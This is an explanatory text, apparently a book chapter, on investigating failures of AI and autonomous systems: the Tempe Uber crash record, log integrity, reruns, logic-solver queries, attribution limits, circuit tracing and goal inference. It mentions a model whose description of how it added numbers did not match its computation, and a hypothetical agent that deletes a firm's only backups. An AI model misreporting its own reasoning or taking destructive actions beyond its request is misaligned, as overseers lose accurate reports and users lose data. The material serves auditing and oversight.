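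Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, to store sensor data and the robot's internal state. For AI agents, the open-source monitoring standard OpenTelemetry has standard names for model calls, tool calls and agent runs, which makes logs from different products easier to compare. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, want to trace a longer chain, from the source data through the model's inference to the decision, the action and its effect. They distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and an agent's action. If the surrounding software blocks a delete command, for example, someone who reads only a log of the model's output might wrongly conclude that the deletion happened.

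### Timing and protecting the records

Each recording device usually has its own clock. If a camera's clock runs half a second ahead of the clock in the brakes, the car can seem to have braked before the obstacle appeared. Investigators can align the records using an event that all the devices registered, such as an impact, and count backwards from there.

A reconstruction can still leave doubts. In Tempe, Uber's system planned to slow the car 0.2 seconds before impact, and the person in the driver's seat took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had begun when the person took the wheel.

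Records also need protection from people who might change them. One method is to store a hash, or fingerprint, of each entry in the entry that follows it. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the stored copy. The editor could hide the change by recomputing the later fingerprints, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest one. This reveals later tampering, but it cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

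### Replaying a run

Investigators can replay a run in two ways. In a playback, they watch the stored data in sequence. In a rerun, they feed the stored inputs into the same version of the software and let it compute its decisions again. A rerun also tests whether the record is complete. If the software repeats its original decisions, the stored inputs probably include everything that mattered, but if it doesn't, something may be missing.

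The investigator can then rerun the agent with only one input changed, for example with the backups labelled as the only copy. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different commands, and the investigator has to compare rates over many reruns. If the agent deletes the backups in 16 of 20 reruns with the original folder name and in 1 of 20 with the new label, the lack of a label was an important cause. If it still deletes them in 15 of 20 with the label, the lack of a label explains almost nothing.

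Another problem arises as soon as the agent departs from its original course. If it now searches another server for a second copy, the log contains no result for that search, because the agent didn't run it originally. The investigator needs a working copy of everything the agent could have reached, as it was that day, and firms rarely keep one.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. At 9:58 in the evening the car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB built this timeline from the system's data:

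| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, a laser sensor) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
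| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path; plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer round; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

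The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds and never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were. None of these predictions had her crossing the road, so the system registered a danger only when she was already partly in front of the car.

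By 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was slowing slightly for a right turn on its planned route. This slowing is easy to mistake for a reaction to the woman.

At 1.2 seconds the system detected an emergency, defined in its design as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or more abruptly than a set limit. The system then withheld braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, if braking as hard as its limits allowed would prevent the collision, it would do so. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

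A rough calculation shows why those limits ruled out a stop. A car moving at speed v with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, the car needed about 27 metres to stop at the system's braking limit, and it had only about 22 metres left. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in just under 21 metres. Full braking at that moment might barely have avoided the collision, if the brakes had acted instantly.

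The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB's job is to prevent further accidents rather than to decide who is liable.

### Data, design documents and interviews

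The recorded data alone would not have supported this account. They show that the car failed to brake for a hazard for one second, but a slow computer or a brake fault might leave a similar gap. Investigators could tell that the delay was deliberate because they had a description of the design. The data also show that her tracking history was unavailable after each new classification, and the design description shows that this was a general rule, not a glitch.

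The NTSB relied on what the companies told it about the reasons behind the design. Uber said it had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. Uber and Volvo both said that Volvo's own emergency braking had to be off while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

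The most important design assumption was that the software did not need to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had reason to doubt this. Its operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers on test drives, Uber trained them for such encounters, and its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The design also assumed that an alert operator would handle emergencies, but the system did not warn the operator when the suppression began.

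The operator said in her interview that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse, but the tablet had registered no touches for the previous 19 minutes. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the drive. The camera never captured the phone in use, so the conclusion that she was watching it depends on combining these records.

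The system stored its classifications of the woman, but they do not show why the software kept changing them, because that depends on its internal calculations. The NTSB also could not determine whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

### Testing what would have prevented it

Volvo and Uber each ran simulations of the crash. Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, but a test by Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, supports the result. In that test, a standard XC90 approached a dummy with a bicycle at the same speed and either missed it or slowed considerably before impact.

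The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes how Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. Uber reported that the newer version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the revised system would have handled the same situation, but weaker evidence about what caused the crash, because Uber had changed several things by then, including how the software treated jaywalkers, how it used tracking history and the braking rules. To separate these causes, an engineer would have to rerun the original software with one change at a time.

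### Questioning a program with a logic solver

Each rerun tests only one altered scenario. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that can test many at once. It translates a decision program into logic and passes the result to a solver, software that works out whether a logical statement can be true.

The main example is a simulated crash at a junction. Another car signals a right turn, so the autonomous car enters the junction without the right of way. The other car goes straight on and they collide. A careful car might have entered because it trusted the signal, while an impatient one might have gone regardless. A third possibility is a car that takes any chance to cause a crash without flagrantly breaking traffic law, perhaps for insurance fraud. The careful car and the crash-seeking one could give the same explanation, that going straight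 would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car nearer its goal.

The investigator starts from the log, which soid can express as equations, such as "the other car's position is 1.376" and "its signal is right". A factual question asks whether the program, given exactly these inputs, decided to move. If so, the car entered by choice and not because its brakes failed. For a counterfactual question, the investigator replaces an equation with a range, such as any position from 1.0 to 1.5, and excludes the actual event. The tool then runs the program with symbols in place of the loosened inputs and collects a formula for every route through the code. The solver examines this statement:

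(scenario and program logic) → behaviour

To determine whether the car *would* do something, the solver searches the scenario for a case in which the car doesn't do it. If it finds none, the car would always behave that way. To determine whether the car *might* do something, the solver needs to find only one case in which the car does it, and it returns that case as an example.

Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car with different rewards. The careful version lost heavily for crashing, the impatient one gained only from speed, and the crash-seeking one gained mainly from crashes. All three moved in the scenario that led to the crash, but they gave different answers to the counterfactual questions:

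| Version | Moves whatever the other car signals? | Moves whatever the other car signals and wherever it is in the range? |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | No |
| Impatient | Yes | Yes |
| Crash-seeking | Yes | No |

Most answers took under 20 seconds, but those about a range of positions took roughly two to five minutes.

The method also covers the code around a trained model. In a second test, a program that sorted people by health risk supplied weight and height in pounds and inches to decision rules that expected metric units. The error made one person's body mass index far too small, and the program put that person at low risk. Examining the rules alone would not have revealed the error, because the rules were sound.

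The solver proves its answers, which no number of reruns can do, but the proofs apply only to the program and log it was given. Judson and colleagues assume that both are genuine. The tool also required a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, and in 2023 it did not support deep neural networks. That excludes the language models behind today's AI agents, for which repeated reruns remain the practical option. And soid shows only what the program would have decided. Volvo's simulation estimated what would have happened on the road, which is why it needed assumptions about how the woman walked.

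### Long runs and several agents

An agent that works for days can leave more records than anyone will read. Investigators have to choose which period to examine, and their choice affects the explanation they reach. In the Tempe crash, examining only the last 1.2 seconds before impact would point them to the braking rules. Starting 5.6 seconds before impact adds the lost tracking history. Going back five months adds Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car instead of two, which the NTSB considered a loss of protection.

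When several agents work together, each log may look reasonable by itself. Suppose one agent asks another whether a second copy of the backups exists. The other finds a folder with a similar name and says yes, so the first deletes the original backups. Neither log shows an obvious mistake, because the problem is the difference between what one agent asked and what the other understood. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want a separate log entry for every handoff between agents. A rerun would also need to include both agents, because interacting agents can behave in ways nobody could predict from each one alone, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out.

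### Records held by the company under investigation

Uber supplied most of the evidence about its own software in the Tempe case. It gave investigators a data summary and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. The group that examined the car's automation was one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior adviser from Volvo. The NTSB compared Uber's data with data from Volvo's recorders and found that they matched on the car's movements. But only Uber's system recorded how the software classified the woman, so the Volvo data could not confirm that part of the timeline.

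The public usually has far less information, especially soon after an event. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV said such incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps taken after similar incidents on 18 May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared clip of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them.

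The order became public on 17 November, and early coverage differed on some details. According to the Technopolis headline, California halted rides nationwide, but the article explains that Waymo chose to extend the pause beyond the state. Potter reports that Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports 13 operating areas, five of them with freeway rides.

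These reports show where the cars went and how the regulator responded, but several explanations fit those facts. The cars may have missed the cones, detected them but misjudged which lane was closed, or relied on a map that did not show the closure. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the kind of data Uber handed over: what the software detected, how it classified each object, which path it planned, and which version was running before and after the repairs in May.

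Even the phrase "trying to pass" goes beyond what a video can show. A car that had classified the patrol cars as slow traffic might move in the same way as one that had recognised a police operation and continued anyway.

The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo could rerun the stored sensor data on its revised software, as Uber did after Tempe. But Waymo holds both the data and the software, so the DMV would have good reason to ask for the original recordings as well as Waymo's summary of the result.

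## Explaining how a system produced its output

The records of the Tempe crash show that Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman, but not why. Finding out requires explaining how a network turned its input into an output. Researchers have two main ways of doing this. Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, usually without describing the steps in between. In circuit analysis, researchers try to trace those steps.

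### Dividing the credit among inputs

Suppose a program scores every folder on a firm's disk from 0 to 1 for how safe it is to delete, and gives the backups 0.9. The score depends on two features. Feature A is that nobody has opened the folder for months, and feature B is that another folder has a similar name. An analyst runs the program on versions of the folder that lack one or both:

| Features present | Score |
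|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

How much A contributes depends on when the analyst adds it. Added first, it raises the score by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. Added after B, it raises the score by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the winnings of a team, averages a feature's contribution over every possible order. For feature i out of n features, it is

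φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in that set, and v is the program's output when only those features are present. With two features, both weights are ½, so A receives (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4 and B receives (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. These add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9.

Calculating the values exactly requires an output for every combination of features, or more than a million outputs for 20 features. SHAP, a widely used tool, therefore estimates the values.

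The two features together add 0.2 beyond their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits this bonus evenly between them. A's value is therefore 0.4, but the backups would have scored 0.5 less if somebody had opened them last week, because B would still be present and the whole bonus would be lost. A reader who sees only the two values cannot tell that the program reacts to the combination. The values also describe only how the program scores folders, so a high value for A is no evidence that unopened folders are safe to delete.

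The values also depend on what "missing" means. A program cannot leave a folder's age blank, so the analyst has to substitute something, such as the age of a typical folder. If the typical folder at this firm is also unopened, removing A changes nothing. The score then starts at 0.5 instead of 0.2, A receives 0 and B receives 0.4. The program and the backups have not changed, but the values now explain why the score is 0.9 rather than 0.5, instead of why it is 0.9 rather than 0.2.

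Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many known failures of these methods to such choices, and conclude that the results are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. An attribution is hard to use as evidence if its reference point is not reported.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

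People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. A refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its scanner software relies on a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of the most popular methods can fail completely at making these predictions.

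Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case being explained.

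Suppose a program scores loan applicants on income alone, the average score is 0.4, and one applicant gets 0.6. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be +0.2, the difference between the two scores. But a small pay rise might raise this applicant's score, or it might lower it if scores have peaked and are falling at that income. The attribution is +0.2 either way, because it compares the applicant's score with the average and does not depend on how the score changes with income nearby.

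Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is general. Choose any attribution for a feature and any behaviour of the model near the case in question, and some model has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore faces the limit

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a model that behaves one way, and specificity is the chance of recognising a model that behaves the other way. Each is calculated for the model that is hardest to recognise. Tossing a coin already gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

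The proof assumes that the model could be any of a wide class, including ordinary neural networks, and that the baseline contains cases some way from the one under study. It does not apply to linear models, whose attributions can be trusted. It is also a worst-case result, so the methods might have done better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether a feature mattered locally. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

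Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary, as in rerunning an agent with the backups relabelled. This answers the question directly, but the analyst has to know which change matters, and people often turn to attribution because they don't know where to look.

Later work has mostly made the problem look worse. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the folder example, scoring A and B as a pair could reveal the 0.2 bonus that the separate scores hide.

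*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. Switching to a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation helps separate them only if their effects differ by enough. When the effects were equal, the order flipped in about half of all comparisons with every version the paper tested. A lender that sends applicants a ranked list of reasons might therefore put "income" above "savings" in one version of a model and below it in the next, without any real change in how much either matters.

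### Attribution and the steps of an agent

Attribution was designed for a single output, but an agent produces a long series of them. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution with a method that reads the agent's log.

They began with a task that suits attribution, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the advertisements slightly and measured how stable the ranking of influential words was, on a scale where 1 means no change. Stability was 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

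They then collected logs from agents on two sets of tasks. In one, an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 airline customer-service requests, such as rebooking a flight. In the other, an agent based on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 research tasks on the web. They used GPT-5 to flag six kinds of fault in each log, without giving it the run's outcome.

In the airline tasks, the clearest warning sign of failure was an agent losing track of the state of the task, such as by working from a booking that had since changed. GPT-5 flagged this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. Flags for incorrect use of a tool were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents recover from such mistakes. In the web tasks, choosing the wrong tool appeared in nearly half of the failures and in none of the successes,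 but there were only two successes.

To use attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success from the six flags and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the flags sensibly overall but could not show where a particular run went wrong. They conclude that agents need explanations based on logs.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to. SHAP was never applied to the language model that chose the agent's actions, so the comparison does not test whether attribution could explain one of those choices. The airline result also depends on about 16 flagged runs, and the published figures are inconsistent, since the paper lists 28 successes and 22 failures but its percentages fit 31 and 19. Finally, Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a flagged fault and failure is mostly correlation.

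Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, take the opposite view and adapt attribution to agents. They object that most existing work looks for errors in failed runs, which leaves actions in other runs unexplained. The agent that deleted the backups, for example, freed the space it had been asked to free, so a tool that searches only failed runs might never have examined that run.

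### Following the calculation inside

Circuit analysis is a branch of mechanistic interpretability that studies circuits, the sets of internal parts and connections that produce particular behaviours. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic has applied to one of its commercial models.

Researchers first look for parts of the model that people can label. Individual neurons are hard to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using a much larger set of units. Training penalises both reproduction errors and having many units active at once. The resulting units often respond to one recognisable thing,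 such as Texas or a rhyme. Researchers also call these units features, though in attribution a feature is an input. They label each unit by reading the texts that activate it most.

They then build a replacement model, a rough copy of the original in which these features take the place of the neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' test on an 18-layer model, which excluded easy prompts, the best copy chose the same next word as the original 50% of the time. So for each prompt they add a correction, called an error node, wherever the copy differs from the original. They also keep the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

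Next comes the tracing of influence. With the attention patterns held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is

influence = activity of the source × weight of the connection

and the influences on a feature simply add up. If one source has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1. If another has an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.2, it contributes −0.6, and the two together give the target 0.4. Ameisen and colleagues draw these influences as a graph that runs from the prompt to the output, and remove the parts that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten while losing a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections can remain, so researchers group features with similar meanings under one label.

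The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Given a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activating "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered Sacramento. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not by itself explain these answers.

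### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One gives an approximate sum, somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 indicates that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph contained nothing like it. The researchers also traced the 95 that the model gave in this conversation and found the same features as when they gave it the sum alone. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to describe addition separately, and that it learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training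 text.

The feature for 6 and 9 turned up in unexpected places, including tables of astronomical measurements and references to scientific papers. In one reference, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The volumes count up from 1959, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that responds to a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature does addition, because a label based only on sums like 36 + 59 would not have predicted this change.

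Such clear results were the exception. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The figure is from March 2025 and covers one model, so it is not a success rate for current tools. But it means the published cases are a selection, and a reader who saw only those cases would think the method more reliable than it was.

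Another known limitation is that the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Suppose an agent deletes a folder whose listing says "only copy". A graph might show that those words had no influence on the delete command, without showing why the model ignored them.

Grouping features by hand takes a long time, but this problem is easier to solve. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the job to a language model. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the model's groups included the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97. They then had it label 1,000 graphs and used another model to pick out those worth a person's time. This makes it practical to examine many more prompts, but it does not reduce the share of the computation that the graphs miss.

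### Several explanations of one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the same tests. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied this in small language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. The questions had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and overwrote their activity with values recorded while the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step, such as "France" instead of "Paris". Overwriting random neurons never had this effect.

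A few of these 12 neurons were often enough to reverse the model's preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it. An analyst who stopped before checking subsets might report that the 12 neurons hold the second step.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks for the wrong reason. Switching off 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the right answer on questions about capitals by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on a question about a different capital also had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they held information specific to Paris.

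It matters whether rival circuits are versions of one mechanism or conflicting explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with common words also worked on rare words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. On this evidence, the circuits are versions of one mechanism, and their differences come from the search for circuits rather than from the model.

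The results in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) are more troubling for anyone who has to file an explanation with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale imagined two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same software but choose different settings, all taken from published work. The model was GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, and it had to work out which person in a sentence receives something. A fixed rule turned each circuit, the set of model components identified as performing the task, into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement.

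Two statements chosen at random differed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to the late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When size was held fixed, the statements differed in about 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the method does find something real. But a regulator who received only one of these statements could not tell whether another analyst would have contradicted it.

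The two studies are compatible, because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale's circuits also differed in function, since they were right about equally often but agreed barely more than chance on which sentences they got right. Both studies used small models and narrow tasks, and neither shows what would happen with a model that runs a modern agent.

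Mahale proposes that a provider declare every defensible setting and file a statement only if a large enough share of the settings supports it. The leading statement falls far short of even the loosest threshold he considered, 80%. Another response is to look for more stable circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes guarantees of stability. Stability makes an explanation repeatable, but the explanation can still be wrong.

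### Circuits in an agent that keeps acting

Most of this research studies a model that produces one word in response to one fixed prompt. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried the same tools on an agent that uses live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. About a third of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. Asked to find a used car, for example, it tried to type into a search box that the page did not have.

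They first trained a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity, to predict these invented actions. Before the model had written a word, the probe scored an invented action higher than a valid one 80% of the time. Pushing the model's activity in the direction the probe had found was an impressive repair, correcting 85% of the invented actions and spoiling 7% of the valid ones.

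The probe falls short as an explanation. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the text format of the action list, the correction lost much of its effect, so the probe had partly learned the format. They also searched for the components responsible, but the best adjustment they found fixed only 8.9% of the inventions. The computation seems to be spread over many parts of the network, and the source of a choice varied from step to step. Scrambling the list changed the agent's choice if the list was its only source, but in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same item before and could recover it from its own history.

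The usual comparison between a good run and a bad one also failed. The researchers deleted the correct action from the list to make the agent invent one, but it did so only 38% of the time, and the two runs then led to different pages. An investigator who reruns an agent from its log has the same problem, but it is worse for circuit analysis, which also needs the two runs to be nearly identical internally.

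*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) scores each step of a task by sampling how the task might continue from there, and uses the scores to follow concepts in the model's internal activity from one step to the next. This suits failures that build up gradually, such as an airline agent losing track of a booking, better than a graph of a single word does.

### Whether the work is useful yet

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by the decisions it makes possible. In one success it cites, robotics researchers identified harmful training demonstrations and got leading results with a third of the original data. In another, researchers extracted chess concepts from a network and taught them to human players. The paper also argues that ordinary tests can detect a failure but cannot show where it comes from, and that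 even a partial explanation can rule out some possible causes.

They acknowledge that much of the field falls short of this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them not actionable enough. Much of the research uses toy tasks. In one comparison, rewording the prompt or training the model further often changed the model's behaviour more effectively than methods based on its internals.

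*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a more sceptical view, warning that mechanistic accounts are often incomplete, that the analysis can scale poorly, and that finding and confirming a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. An intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

The web agent complicates both positions. People could correct its inventions without understanding them, so a successful repair is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. If regulators accepted usefulness as the test of an explanation, a company could pass with a probe that stops working when the page format changes. Usefulness is a good reason to fund the research, but an auditor also needs evidence that the explanation is true.

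### What an auditor can use

An auditor who receives a mechanism account can ask for the evidence behind it. The most valuable evidence is the record of interventions on the original model, because each one tested a prediction that could have failed. The auditor should also ask how many prompts the analysts tried before they found a clear case, how much of the computation is left unexplained in error nodes, and whether other reasonable settings give the same account. If the provider cannot answer, the account is only an illustration of how the system might work.

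With good answers, the account could show things that a log cannot, such as that a lending model relied on an applicant's address, or that a system's description of its own method was false, as with the carried 1. But producing such an account normally requires access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private for their most capable models. An outside auditor may have to rely on the developer's analysis, much as the NTSB had to rely on Uber for its software's classifications. Lindsey and colleagues caution against treating their method as ready for safety audits, because it could easily miss the computation that matters.

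Even a complete account of how a system produced its output would not establish the system's purpose. Suppose a graph showed that the size of the backup folder had activated "delete" in the storage agent. An agent trying to carry out the employee's request might well start with the largest folder, and so might one that aimed only to reduce disk usage. To tell which kind of agent it was, an investigator would have to know what it would do with a large folder that people plainly needed, which a graph of one decision would not show.

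The feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 has the same limitation. It performed the same computation whether the model was solving a sum, dating an issue of *Polymer* or completing an astronomical table. Its connections show what it computes, but the purpose of the result depended on the task.

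## Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour

A record of many decisions might show whether the storage agent was carrying out the employee's request or simply reducing disk usage, even if a graph of one decision does not. If the agent chooses large folders over unused ones whatever people ask of it, its goal probably has something to do with size. People often infer each other's goals this way, and researchers have developed formal methods for doing so. The mathematics shows how much the person drawing the inference has to assume.

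### Inverse reinforcement learning

Training with a reward searches for behaviour that scores well, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour the best available. Researchers have mostly used it to learn what people want by watching them, but the calculation is the same for a machine. A reward is usually much shorter than a list of what the system does in every situation, and it also predicts what the system will do in a new environment.

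Suppose the storage agent can delete one of two folders that nobody has opened for months, and it chooses the larger. At least three rewards fit:

| Reward | Deleting the 40 GB folder earns | Deleting the 5 GB folder earns |
|---|---|---|
| One point per gigabyte freed | 40 | 5 |
| One point per unused folder removed | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing, whatever happens | 0 | 0 |

No option beats the 40 GB folder under any of these rewards, so the choice is consistent with all of them. Observing the agent in another situation can rule some of them out. If it has to choose between a 60 GB folder in daily use and an unused 5 GB folder, a reward for gigabytes favours the first and a reward for removing unused folders favours the second. But no situation can rule out a reward that is always zero, because every choice is then equally good. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that the answer is not unique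 in 2000, in one of the first papers on the method.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains that some of the ambiguity is harmless or can be resolved. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Observing the agent in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity if the agent always chooses optimally. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, this requires an agent that sees everything relevant, chooses perfectly and generalises perfectly, and an observer who can design the environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

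Early algorithms excluded the reward that is zero everywhere by picking the one under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But a log of the agent's behaviour is not enough to tell whether that reward matches its real goal.

Real agents also make mistakes, so many later methods assume that an agent is "noisily" rational and usually, but not always, takes the better option:

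probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, an agent with a β of 1 takes the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with a β of 3 takes it 95% of the time. At a β of zero, the agent chooses at random.

This method works for errors that vary from one occasion to the next, but not for an error the agent repeats. If the storage agent always mistakes backups for spare copies, it deletes them every time, and someone using the method would conclude that the agent values deleting backups.

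### Different goals or poor planning

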